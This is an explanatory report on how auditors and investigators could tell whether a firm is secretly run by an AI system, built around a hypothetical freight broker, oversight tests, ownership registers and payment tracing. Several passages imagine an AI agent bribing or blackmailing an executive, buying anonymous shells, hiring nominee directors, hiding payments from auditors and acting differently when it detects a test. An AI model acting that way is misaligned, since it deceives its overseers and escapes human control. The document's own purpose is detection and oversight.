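An executive's sincere claim that she makes the decisions doesn't prove that she does, and her override rate doesn't show whether she agrees with the software or merely defers to it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this figure as a reason to ask whether the officers were judging for themselves.

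Two decision-makers can agree almost that often without either influencing the other. Suppose the freight broker's chief executive and the planning system each decide whether a proposal is worth signing, each is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right about 90.25% of proposals and both wrong about 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. If each were right 97.5% of the time, they would agree on about 95%. Police officers are unlikely to predict violence that accurately, so those in Spain probably defer to the software to some extent. But officers and software that work from the same facts would also share some mistakes, which would raise their agreement even without deference.

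A low override rate can also reflect fear of the employer. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) reports that a handbook for Polish job centre staff included a warning that the system recorded every change they made. The staff rarely overrode the software because they feared punishment for errors.

An auditor therefore needs to find the cases in which the executive and the system would disagree if each decided independently. The EDPS describes a check in which two people assess the same case without knowing each other's answer. At the freight broker, the auditor could give 200 of the planning system's past proposals to an outside freight buyer. Suppose the chief executive rejected seven of them. If the outside buyer would have rejected eight, her low override rate probably means the software is good. If the buyer would have rejected 36, she has probably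 not been checking, and the contracts on which they differ are the ones to investigate.

### Two measures of influence

Psychologists study advice by having a "judge" form a view, hear from an "advisor" and give a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers have adapted this arrangement to AI advisors. When the answer is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

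weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely.

Suppose the chief executive writes down £640 a load as a fair price for the twelve-month contract before she opens the morning's proposals. The planning system recommends £700, and she signs at £694. Her weight of advice is (694 − 640) / (700 − 640), or 0.9.

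A weight of 0.9 is high by laboratory standards. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found an average weight of 0.41 for advice from a personal AI system and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. But 0.9 could still be right for the chief executive. If her price estimates are typically wrong by £60 and the system's by £20, and their errors are unrelated, the best combination gives the system's estimate a weight of 60² / (60² + 20²) = 0.9. The auditor can't call her weight excessive without knowing how accurate she and the system are.

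The formula becomes unreliable when the first judgement is close to the advice. If the chief executive had first written £698 and then signed at £700, her weight would be 1, although the advice moved her by only £2. The forecasting experiment therefore excluded cases where the gap was less than five units. It also counted any weight above 1 as 1 and any weight below 0 as 0, but an auditor should keep the original values. If she had first written £640 and then signed at £730, her weight would be 1.5, and the auditor would want to know who had suggested paying more than the £700 the software recommended.

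The weight of advice requires a first judgement, which the freight broker's old records don't contain. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a measure that an auditor can calculate from a log of recommendations and outcomes. They define a human's responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's part is known:

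responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome and Y is the system's recommendation. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty and equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. A decision that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and one whose outcome is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Z|Y) is the average entropy left in the outcome after learning the recommendation. The result ranges from 0, if the recommendation always determines the outcome, to 1, if the two are unrelated. Responsibility here means causal contribution, not blame.

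Suppose hauliers make the freight broker 1,000 offers in two weeks. The planning system recommends 500 and discards the rest, and the chief executive signs 475 of the 500. An auditor who didn't know the recommendations would be almost completely unsure whether any given offer had become a contract, with an entropy of 0.998 bits. Knowing the recommendations would remove all doubt about the discarded offers and leave 0.286 bits for each recommended one, an average of 0.143 bits across all 1,000. The chief executive's responsibility is 0.143 / 0.998, or about 14%. It would be about 29% if she also saw the discarded offers and accepted 25 of them.

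If an auditor left out the discarded offers, the formula would give the absurd result that the chief executive was 100% responsible. The system recommended signing all 500 proposals that reached her, so knowing its recommendation would remove no uncertainty about the outcomes.

The measure also doesn't distinguish judgement from chance. A chief executive who rejected 25 proposals at random would score the same 14%. One who always reached the same correct answer as the system independently would score 0, because the measure counts only what the system's recommendation doesn't predict.

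Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students who played quality inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective, while a red or green light showed the system's classification. Douer and Meyer varied how well the students and the system could tell good products from bad, and compared each group's responsibility with the value for someone who used both sources of information perfectly.

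| Students | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The less accurate students kept far more influence over the accurate system than they should have and would have done better by obeying the light, so a high score doesn't prove good management. An executive can also score low without having given up control, since even an accurate inspector making perfect use of an equally accurate system would score only 47%.

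### Recording her view before the advice

Most practical ideas for testing come from data protection regulators. European and British law restricts important decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing", so regulators need to know whether a human really took part. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, explains that a token gesture or rubber stamp doesn't count. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance testing will range from checklists to experiments that measure whether overseers catch a system's bad outputs.

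The freight broker would pass most checklists, because its chief executive is allowed to refuse a proposal and knows how to. Experiments are more promising, but regulators designed theirs to test whether a clerk is attentive. An auditor who suspects that someone has bribed the chief executive, or is deceiving her, would have to adapt those experiments.

One test is to have the chief executive record her own decision before she sees the system's advice. *Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. They first made a private forecast for the following month, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025). Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic, more confident and less accurate, while those who talked to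 their peers became more cautious and more accurate. The experiment covered only one share, and none of the participants had an obvious reason to hide who was influencing them. But it shows that the procedure is practical with senior people and that a chatbot can lead them away from a better first answer.

The EDPS suggests recording a first decision when the task isn't urgent. That would include the freight broker's twelve-month contract but not a booking that expires at nine.

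Under open management, the chief executive might leave the form blank and point to the board's resolution that the planning system buys the freight. If she had come to defer to the system, she would probably write a rough figure and then move almost all the way to the system's price on every contract. A paid or threatened front might write a well-informed figure and abandon it without being able to explain why, particularly on the worst contracts. If one investor were steering the software towards his own haulier, her behaviour might look like deference, but the gaps between her figures and the system's would favour that haulier. The system's price might be £30 above her estimate on each of his contracts, while the differences for other hauliers averaged about zero.

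A chief executive who knew about the test could get the proposals the night before and write down similar figures. Her estimates would then be suspiciously accurate, since an honest buyer should sometimes miss by a fair amount. She could also write down an artificially low figure, then pretend the system had persuaded her to move halfway back to a price she had already agreed. Both tricks would be harder if she had to give her estimate before the planning system produced its own.

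### Planting faults and changing the options

In a March 2025 consultation draft, the Dutch authority suggested recurring "mystery-shopping actions", in which an organisation feeds its staff misleading data or outputs to see whether they object. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the authority had developed its guidelines by July 2025. X-ray security screening already uses planted faults. Software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable times and immediately shows the operator whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this mainly to keep people alert.

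People with nothing to hide often fail such tests. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who received one combined recommendation overrode it in 41.9% of the cases where it was wrong. Participants who also saw the system's separate assessment of each kind of data, which should have helped them spot conflicts, overrode wrong advice only 35.8% of the time. The extra detail made people more willing to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Because ordinary participants miss more than half of the faults, one missed fault is very weak evidence that the system decides, and an auditor should compare the freight broker's chief executive with other people in her position.

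If the executive signs a planted contract at twice the market price, her reaction afterwards may reveal more than the signature. Under open management, she would see no reason to apologise, because checking prices was never her job. A deferential executive would probably be embarrassed. A front might notice the fault and sign anyway, or delay until she had asked somebody what to do. The auditor could also look for an investor behind the software by planting a recommendation that takes work away from the investor's haulier. If the investor complains about a purchase he had no official reason to know about, he has revealed his involvement.

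A chief executive who knows about the test could reject a few proposals at random, hoping to include the false ones the auditor planted. The planning system could also warn her, since it has a record of the proposals it drafted and could identify any others. The auditor could avoid this by corrupting the data the system uses, such as a fuel price, but a good system might correct the error before it reached her. The auditor must also be able to stop a planted contract before it goes out, or the test could cause harm.

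Frequent testing may also make honest people more timid. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can discourage staff from questioning an algorithm, and the Polish handbook suggests that this can happen easily.

Planted faults test only the proposals that reach the chief executive, so they don't show who controls which proposals she sees. She could study all 500 recommendations carefully and still have no influence over the 500 offers that the software discarded. The EDPS notes that decision-support systems can steer people by filtering their options. An auditor could test for this by restoring some discarded offers, removing some recommended ones and changing their order. For executives, this test is so far only a proposal.

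If the chief executive often chose the restored offers, she would still be exercising judgement, but the software had been controlling which offers she saw. A deferential executive would probably choose whichever offer carried the "recommended" label, even after the auditor had moved it. A front who had been told to choose a particular haulier might reject several better offers and ask why it was missing from the list. If an investor were using the software to favour his haulier, the discarded offers might include cheaper bids from its competitors. Under open management, filtering offers would be part of the job the board had given the system, so the auditor would check whether it had followed the board's instructions.

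The chief executive would struggle to stage this test because she might not know what was on the original list. But whoever controlled the software could give the auditor a false list, so the auditor should ask the hauliers directly what they had offered.

### Working without the system

The Dutch authority also proposes giving staff some cases to decide entirely without the algorithm. Something similar happened by accident at Andon Market when its AI manager, Luna, was offline and two visitors couldn't buy mugs. The outage showed that the shop depended on Luna, which nobody had hidden. Many companies would have similar trouble if their email failed, so how the decisions change matters more than whether work slows down.

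With the system off, a deferential chief executive at the freight broker would probably buy slowly and make some mistakes, but she would make the decisions herself. Under open management, the firm would follow whatever backup plan the board had approved or openly stop buying. If the firm kept buying from the same hauliers at the same prices, the chief executive might be getting instructions another way, though she might also have learned the system's habits. A front waiting for orders might delay even simple purchases and give poor excuses. If an investor had been steering the software, his haulier's share of the work might drop during the shutdown and recover when the system returned. That pattern would be strong evidence, because the chief executive would have no reason to produce it.

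Freight rates also move for ordinary reasons, so the auditor should withdraw the system on randomly chosen days or routes and compare them with the rest. This would cost less than a long shutdown, which few boards would accept. A chief executive who knew the dates in advance could stockpile instructions, run a copy of the software on another computer or postpone important contracts, so the auditor would have to keep the dates from her.

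While the system is off, the auditor can also ask the chief executive to explain past decisions. The Dutch authority wants staff to be able to justify accepting or rejecting an algorithm's output. Asking for reasons is standard in any audit, but using the answers to identify a hidden controller is still only a proposal.

A chief executive who had considered the twelve-month contract could probably explain why she chose a fixed price and what would have made her refuse, while one who had deferred to the software might remember only that it rated the haulier highly. Under open management, she could refer the auditor to the system's log without embarrassment. A front might understand the market well but be vague about one haulier. If an investor had manipulated the software, the chief executive might sincerely repeat a false explanation it had given her, so the auditor would also have to check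 her reasons against the market.

This test is the easiest to fake, since software can write a persuasive explanation for the executive to memorise. The auditor should question her in person and change the facts, for instance by asking whether she would still sign if diesel rose by 10%. Even then, an honest expert might do badly. The Dutch authority observes that human judgement is sometimes "nothing more than a feeling", which is hard to defend against an algorithm's precise score. An experienced freight buyer may have good reasons to distrust a haulier but explain them less clearly than a front who has rehearsed.

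### Ordering a stop

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but no longer provide it. It suggests examining whether reviewers were able to change outcomes, and whether the organisation can still slow, challenge and stop a system. The freight broker's board could test this by ordering the planning system to stop negotiating with one haulier, or to stop buying altogether, for a week.

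Companies have given such stop orders, though not to find out who was in control. Amazon suspended enforcement of its staffing software's recommendations when one warehouse manager asked, and Claudius and its AI boss obeyed a forged board document. A successful stop order therefore shows only that the system will obey someone who appears to have authority, and that person may not have the legal right to give orders.

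If open management is working properly, the planning system stops and the board learns what the pause costs. A deferential chief executive would probably carry out the order but worry about how the firm would cope. If she is a front, purchases might continue under another login, or she might soon find an emergency that required restarting the system. An investor who had been steering the software might object to the order at a board meeting, and more strongly when it affected his haulier.

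A hidden controller could pass this test by doing nothing for a week, and anyone patient enough to run a company secretly could presumably wait that long. An AI agent might also behave better because it recognised a test, as seems to have happened in the blackmail experiments. The order would reveal more if it came just before a contract the suspected controller badly wanted and lasted long enough to put the contract at risk. But if the suspicions were wrong, the board might lose a good contract.

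### Why most flagged firms would be innocent

Suppose an inspector uses one of these tests on 1,000 firms, 10 of which are secretly run by AI systems. The test catches 90% of those 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It flags nine AI-run firms and about 50 others, so only about 15% of the flagged firms (9 of about 59) are secretly run by AI.

The inspector then gives the flagged firms a second test with the same error rates. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it flags about eight of the nine true cases and between two and three of the other firms. The share of true cases among the flagged firms rises to about 77% (8.1 out of 10.6), but the inspector has missed about two of the original 10.

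The odds that a firm is secretly AI-run start at 1 to 99. A positive result is 18 times as likely for a secretly AI-run firm as for any other (90% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 18, to 2 to 11. A second positive result raises them to 36 to 11, but only if the tests make unrelated mistakes, which would be hard to arrange. An overworked executive who misses a planted fault is also likely to explain her decisions poorly, so a test of her reasons would probably flag her too.

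The table shows how the result changes under less favourable assumptions.

| Situation | True cases flagged | Other firms flagged | Share of flagged firms that are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Two tests with unrelated mistakes | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Two tests, the second of which also flags half of the firms wrongly flagged by the first | 8.1 | 24.8 | 25% |
| One test that catches only 30% of true cases because their executives stage their answers | 3 | 49.5 | 6% |

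These figures are invented, because nobody knows how many companies AI systems secretly run or how accurate the tests would be. If AI secretly ran only one firm in 1,000, a positive result on a single test would be right less than 2% of the time. An inspector would do better to test firms that already looked suspicious, because those firms would be more likely to be AI-run before any test.

Many of the wrongly flagged firms would probably have executives who defer to the system. Their boards might be glad to know this, but an inspector who accused the firms of hiding an AI controller would usually be wrong. The most useful additional test would be one that an executive couldn't fail through ordinary deference, such as whether one haulier lost business when the planning system was off.

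### Bribed, threatened or convinced

Suppose the freight broker's chief executive has signed a planted contract, moved all the way to the system's price and resisted a stop order. She might be taking money for her signature, afraid that someone will reveal a secret, or convinced that the planning system makes better freight decisions than she does. She could behave the same way in every test whichever motive she has, and she might be most stubborn if she is convinced, because she would believe that the auditor is damaging the company.

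Loyalty to the company can produce similar behaviour. The EDPS describes experiments and interviews by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involving 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A chief executive who signs an apparently bad contract may likewise think the board wants her to, perhaps because it has praised her for speed and never asked about price.

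The tests measure what the executive does, but she might act the same way whether she was bribed, threatened or convinced that the system is right. Payments to her would be better evidence of a bribe than the tests, and a threatened executive might talk if the auditor offered her protection. A convinced executive would have nothing to confess, and if she had checked the system's record carefully, her confidence in it might be justified.

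A chief executive who takes bribes only occasionally would be even harder to catch. At 50 proposals a day, she handles about 12,500 a year. If she runs the business honestly but takes a bribe to sign one contract, a random sample of 40 proposals has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The auditor would do better to start with the few contracts large enough to be worth a bribe.

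## What ownership registers and payment records can show

If the freight broker's chief executive took a bribe to sign one large contract, tests of her behaviour can't identify who paid her, but records might. Many governments keep registers of the people who own or control companies, and banks keep records of who paid whom. Governments set up the registers mainly to catch money launderers, so they designed the forms on the assumption that a human is always in control.

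### How a name gets onto a register

A company normally reports its own beneficial owners. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets anti-money-laundering standards that more than 180 countries have committed to follow. According to FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023), each company must find out who its beneficial owners are, and a public body must hold that information in a register or have an equally quick way to get it. A useful entry gives the owner's name, nationality, date of birth and means of controlling the company, such as holding 40% of the shares.

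Somebody should then check that the person is who he claims to be and really is the beneficial owner. A passport is usually enough to confirm his identity. Confirming his role is harder, because share certificates, board resolutions and powers of attorney show only what people have put in writing. In FATF's reviews, only 9% of countries were effective at preventing the misuse of companies, the worst result in any area it assesses.

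FATF sets out an order in which to look for the name:

1. Ownership. The company reports any human whose shares, held directly or through other companies, reach a threshold. Each country chooses its own threshold, up to a maximum of 25%.
2. Control by other means. The company reports anyone who controls it without owning that many shares, perhaps through a power to appoint most of the senior managers, a loan that converts into votes, or family ties.
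3. The senior managing official. If the company can't identify a beneficial owner, it reports the human who holds the top management job.

Suppose the threshold is 25% and each of the freight broker's five investors owns 20%, so none of them owns enough to count. An investor who secretly wrote the planning system's instructions might count as controlling the firm by other means, but nobody else knows he wrote them and he doesn't want to report himself. The firm therefore reports its chief executive. FATF concedes that informal control is harder to detect and will matter less in routine data collection.

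If no human is behind the planning system, that entry is correct, and the firm has complied with the rules even if the chief executive hasn't made a real decision for two years. A firm with a majority shareholder would report that shareholder instead, even if he had left everything to software. Only a company with no human owner and no human manager, such as Bayern's LLC without members, would have nobody to report, and its founder could avoid this by giving someone a job title before leaving.

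Tax Justice Network's *Drilling down to the real owners* (2020) objects that naming a senior manager blurs the meaning of beneficial ownership and legitimises nominee directors. The 2023 guidance partly addresses this by requiring the company to record the manager as a senior manager, not as its owner. EU law makes the difference more visible, because a company that identifies no beneficial owner must file a statement saying so, along with details of its senior managers, according to Mondaq's *Understanding the EU's AML Framework*. An investigator could search for these statements, but many ordinary companies with scattered shareholders would file them too.

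### Buying a company by email

An AI agent could try to get a company with no traceable owner by asking a corporate service provider, which forms companies for clients and files the papers. These firms are supposed to identify their clients. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes a test of whether they did so in 2010 and 2011.

The researchers used Google to find 3,773 providers in 182 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider would need. They assigned versions of the email at random so that differences between the replies would reflect the wording and not the choice of firms. In the basic version, the consultant came from a country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In other versions, the consultant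 worked on government procurement in a country such as Uzbekistan, or advised Muslim charities from Saudi Arabia. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

A reply counted as fully compliant if the provider asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, partly compliant if the provider asked for weaker proof, and non-compliant if the provider asked for no documents. In 48% of all replies, the provider did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% the provider asked for none. One provider told a client with a terrorist profile that it could form the company anonymously for an extra $25.

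American firms did particularly badly. In the US sample, 41.5% of those that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Firms in tax havens were more careful than those in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A client would have had to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens to get an untraceable company, but only about 10 in OECD countries.

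Mentioning the rules or the penalties did not make firms more likely to comply. When the client offered extra money, demands for certified documents in the international sample fell from 18.9% of approaches to 14.2%. The researchers' summary says they "fell precipitously", which seems too strong. Offers of a company with no documents at all also fell in the same sample, from 8.7% to 6.0%. The money may have made some firms less strict, but it did not make complete anonymity easier to buy.

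*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares this experiment with a second one from 2020 and 2021, which used about 5,400 approaches.

| Result of the approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identity document required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Weaker proof of identity required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
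| No proof of identity required | 8.7% | 10% |

Firms seem to have become slightly worse, although the researchers warn that the differences may be too small to matter and that they drew the two samples differently. Many governments had created ownership registers in the meantime, but often didn't check the entries. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and a Mr XXXXXX.

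The experiment closely approximates what an AI agent might try, because the clients were fictitious and dealt with the firms only by email. However, it measured offers, and a firm might have asked for more before handing over a company. The agent would also want a bank account. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed a variety of shell companies and used them to request accounts from internationally connected banks around the world. Like the incorporation firms, the banks responded in much the same way whether the client looked risky or harmless.

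### Directors for hire

A company that needs a human director can hire a nominee. Sark, a small island in the English Channel, was once a well-known source of them. The Irish Times' *Residents are tops in Sark Lark money spinner* reports that many of its 550 inhabitants served as company directors for an annual fee. Locals once met visitors off the ferry to offer their services, and up to 25 residents were directors of thousands of Irish companies. According to The Independent, a British government report found that some islanders presented themselves as directors but passed all of a director's duties to the companies' owners.

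In 1999 the British government went to court to disqualify Philip Croshaw, a nominee director from Sark who had signed company documents thousands of times. Ministers called this a "fatal blow" to the trade, according to *Nominee directors*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Guernsey, whose financial rules covered Sark, began licensing nominee services in 2000. Some of the directors moved, and the Guernsey Press (2012) reported that three former residents had appeared in a Guardian investigation of sham directors around the world. That investigation identified more than 19,000 companies that used a group of about 20 nominees, according to ICIJ's *Front men disguise offshore game's real players* (2012).

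Nominee services are now sold online. HMRC's *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services* describes firms that sell a new company, a nominee and a mailbox as a package, with discounts for bulk orders. HMRC treats these firms as higher risk because their clients use nominees to conceal who is in charge. FATF uses the term "signature for sale" for arrangements in which the nominee's only role is to hide the owner. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) documents nominees who signed undated resignation letters so that the owner could dismiss them at any time, even retroactively.

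An investigator with a searchable register can easily find a person who is a director of 950 companies. Someone who fronts for only one company is much harder to spot, and the freight broker's chief executive would look like any other director. FATF accepts that relatives, friends and employees often stand in for the real controller without a written contract. In such cases it recommends relying less on prevention and more on punishing false declarations.

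It also requires countries to make nominees disclose whom they act for, to license them, or to ban them. But only an individual or a legal person can count as the one giving instructions, as with shadow directors in UK law. A director who took orders from an AI agent with no human behind it would therefore have nobody to disclose, and might not even count as a nominee.

### The rules in late 2026

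The United States has largely abandoned its federal ownership register. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), but an interim rule exempted all US companies in March 2025. On 11 August 2026, the Treasury announced that the exemption was permanent (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete the information it already holds about US persons. The final rule took effect on 14 August (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026).

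Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their owners, but only the foreign ones. New York has its own disclosure law for foreign LLCs registered in the state, which took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The Treasury says the federal change will relieve millions of small businesses without compromising national security, though its announcement gives no evidence for the security claim. An American LLC run by software no longer has to name anyone to FinCEN, so an investigator would have to rely on other records, such as the "responsible party" on the company's tax form or whatever its bank collected.

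Since 18 November 2025, new company directors in Britain have had to prove their identity before taking office. Existing directors and "people with significant control", the British term for a company's beneficial owners, were given a year to do so. Companies House (2025), the agency that keeps the register, announced the change. More than seven million people have to comply, according to Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks*. Cogency Global's *Director ID Verification in the UK* (2026) reports that nearly four million had done so by June. The year ends on 17 November 2026, and acting as a director without verification is an offence, as Law Debenture's *Millions of directors still unverified* explains.

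These checks should keep out directors who don't exist, including any that an AI agent invents. They don't show whether a real director makes the decisions. The freight broker's chief executive could verify her identity in minutes and keep signing whatever the planning system sent her. The main benefit here is probably that an agent would have to recruit and rely on a real person, whom investigators could find and question.

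From 10 July 2027, a single regulation will govern how companies throughout the EU identify and disclose their beneficial owners, according to Baker McKenzie's *UBO & transparency register* (2026). A directive adopted alongside it requires each country to keep a central register and ensure that the entries are accurate. The EU has restricted who can see the registers, but Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) describes the package as an improvement overall.

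Those limits followed a court ruling that ended public access to the registers. Authorities can search them without restriction, and banks and other regulated businesses can use them to check clients, according to Mondaq's *Beneficial ownership register*. Anyone else must show a legitimate interest. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* says the law presumes that journalists, campaigners and academics have one if their work concerns money laundering or related crimes. A haulier who only wants to know whether software is running one of his customers might have trouble qualifying. Countries had until July 2025 to adopt the first of these access rules.

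### How bribes come to light

Payments can reveal relationships that a register misses. The OECD's *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014) analysed 427 concluded cases of companies or individuals bribing foreign officials. About one in three came to light because the company reported itself, often in the hope of a lighter penalty, according to Eastwest's *Bribery and corruption*. Cooperation between countries' law enforcement agencies uncovered 13%, and journalists uncovered 5%.

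Whistleblowers uncovered only five cases, or 2%. The OECD's *The Role of Whistleblowers in the Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017) adds that most of them reported internally instead of going to the authorities. It still describes whistleblowers as important, because they often provide evidence that a prosecution depends on.

According to the OECD, companies that reported themselves had most often found the bribery through internal audits, which accounted for 24% of those cases. Checks before a merger or acquisition accounted for 7%, internal whistleblowers for 5% and checks before a stock market listing for 4%. Companies reported themselves in a third of all the bribery cases, so internal audits exposed only about 8% of the total. The figures exclude bribery that nobody discovered.

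Most of these routes would work poorly at a company whose chief executive was a front. She would probably have a large say in whether the company reported itself. If the AI agent also kept the accounts and read the internal mail, it could hide a payment from the auditor or intercept a complaint. The company would also have fewer employees to notice anything. Even in the OECD's cases, company managers knew about the bribe in 41% and the managing director was directly involved in 12%. A sale of the company would offer a better chance of discovery, because the buyer would bring in accountants who were independent of the chief executive and the AI agent.

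### What to look for in an executive's finances

The average bribe in the OECD's cases was worth 10.9% of the transaction and 34.5% of the profits, according to Private Banker International. Suppose the freight broker's twelve-month contract is worth £2 million and the haulier expects a profit of £200,000. At 10.9% of the contract, the bribe would be £218,000, which would leave the haulier with a loss. At 34.5% of the profit, it would be £69,000, which is more believable in a business with thin margins. Both averages come from companies that bribed foreign officials, mostly for public contracts, so they are a rough guide to what an executive might accept for her signature.

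A haulier or an investor would not normally pay more than they expected to gain, but an AI agent might if it wanted control of the company for a reason other than profit. It could also pay much less, since a modest second salary might be enough for an executive with debts. So the investigator shouldn't look only for a large payment around the date of the contract.

A simple way to find hidden income is to compare what the executive earned with what she spent and saved. Suppose she takes home £90,000 in a year, spends £70,000 and pays £10,000 off her mortgage. Her savings should rise by about £10,000. If they rise by £60,000, she has £50,000 to explain. It may be an inheritance or a gift from her parents. The calculation will also miss money that she keeps abroad or that somebody pays to her brother. Many countries require public officials to declare their assets, but the investigator will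 seldom have such a declaration to start from for a company executive.

The investigator would also look for a pattern in the payments. Regular transfers that began when she stopped rejecting proposals, or that paused when she refused one, would be more suspicious than a single deposit. A bribe may also be a loan that nobody expects her to repay, a consulting fee, or a job for a relative.

Payment to a front can even look like ordinary pay. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Common Typologies of Abuse of Legal Persons and Arrangements* describes two companies that won software contracts from a Russian state agency although neither had the relevant expertise. The official owners of one were fronts who received a salary from the company. The man who controlled them was the brother of the agency's head of research. At the freight broker, an investigator should therefore ask who approved the chief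 executive's salary and bonuses, and whether the planning system had any part in paying them.

Tracing the payer is most useful when the controller could be software. A bank account belongs to a person or an organisation, so an AI agent that pays through a bank has to use somebody else's money or name. The investigator can ask the bank who opened the account and who funded it. The answer may be another front, since most of the cases in the OECD's report involved intermediaries, but the investigator will have someone to question. If the agent paid from a cryptocurrency wallet, the investigator may find no name until the executive converts the money into pounds.

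An auditor can examine the company's accounts but usually can't demand the chief executive's private bank statements. An investigator needs her consent or legal powers to get those. FATF expects countries to let their authorities compel banks to produce financial records, but the authorities will normally want some evidence before they use this power. That evidence might come from company payments, an unusual contract or a failed behavioural test.

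### When nobody pays the executive

Bank statements with no unexplained income make a bribe less likely, but they don't rule out blackmail. A threatened executive may sign to keep a secret or her job and receive no money for it, so her savings grow no faster than her salary would explain.

Payment can also turn into coercion. FATF describes people in financial difficulty who sign for bogus companies in return for money, often without a contract, and who may then be forced to continue. The bank records in such a case would show one or two payments at the start, but the person would go on signing unpaid for years, so the end of the payments does not show that the arrangement has ended.

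A blackmailer can demand money as well as obedience, so a human front may be making payments rather than receiving them. In that case, unexplained withdrawals or a sudden loan against her house would reveal more than deposits. But they could just as easily be the result of gambling or a divorce, which she might also be unwilling to discuss.

The best evidence that an executive was threatened is usually the message itself. If she deleted it, a copy may survive in a backup, on the company's mail server or on the phone of a friend she asked for advice. She may also have consulted a lawyer, searched for advice on blackmail or started to write to the police. The investigator should also find out what the threat could have been about, and who or what had access to that information. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the secret was in the company's email.

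The timing of a chief executive's decisions can help show whether she defers out of fear or habit. Habitual deference usually develops over months as her checks become shorter and rarer, but a threat can change her behaviour overnight. Suppose the freight broker's chief executive argues against the twelve-month contract on Monday and signs it without comment on Wednesday, having received no money or new information in between. She might have been persuaded in an unrecorded conversation. But if she also offered to resign on Tuesday and withdrew the offer on Wednesday morning, the investigator should ask her what happened on Tuesday night, in private and away from the company's email.

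## Tracing an AI system's actions to the people behind it

Suppose the chief executive shows the investigator an email that frightened her. The investigator has to work out which system or person sent it and who is behind the sender, a task called attribution. An AI agent works through services that other firms run, so its actions usually leave records in several places, but no single firm has all of them.

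### One payment, four sets of records

A payment is easier to trace than an email. When the freight broker's planning system pays the haulier £38,000 at 9:14 one morning for a week's work under the twelve-month contract, four organisations record the payment.

| Who has the records | What they show | Who can demand them in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The haulier | The invoice, the emails and the money received | Police or a claimant, with a court order |
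| The bank | Who opened the account, who may authorise payments, and which login sent this one | Police or a claimant, with a court order |
| The freight broker | The planning system's instructions, its log and any human approval | The board, the company's auditor, a liquidator, or police with a court order |
| The model provider, whose AI model the planning system uses | The customer's account and, for a time, the text that the model received and wrote | The freight broker under its contract; otherwise a court, often a foreign one |

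The haulier knows that the broker paid, but can't tell whether a person wrote the emails. The bank can see that the payment came through a connection it set up for the planning system and not from the chief executive's phone, but it doesn't know why the broker paid. To find out, the investigator needs the broker's log, which shows that the planning system matched the invoice to the contract at 9:13.

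The log also contains the system's standing instructions. Suppose someone added a line in March instructing the system to prefer this haulier, and the change history shows which account was used. If the account belongs to one of the five investors, the investigator can link the instruction to that investor, although someone else may have used the investor's password.

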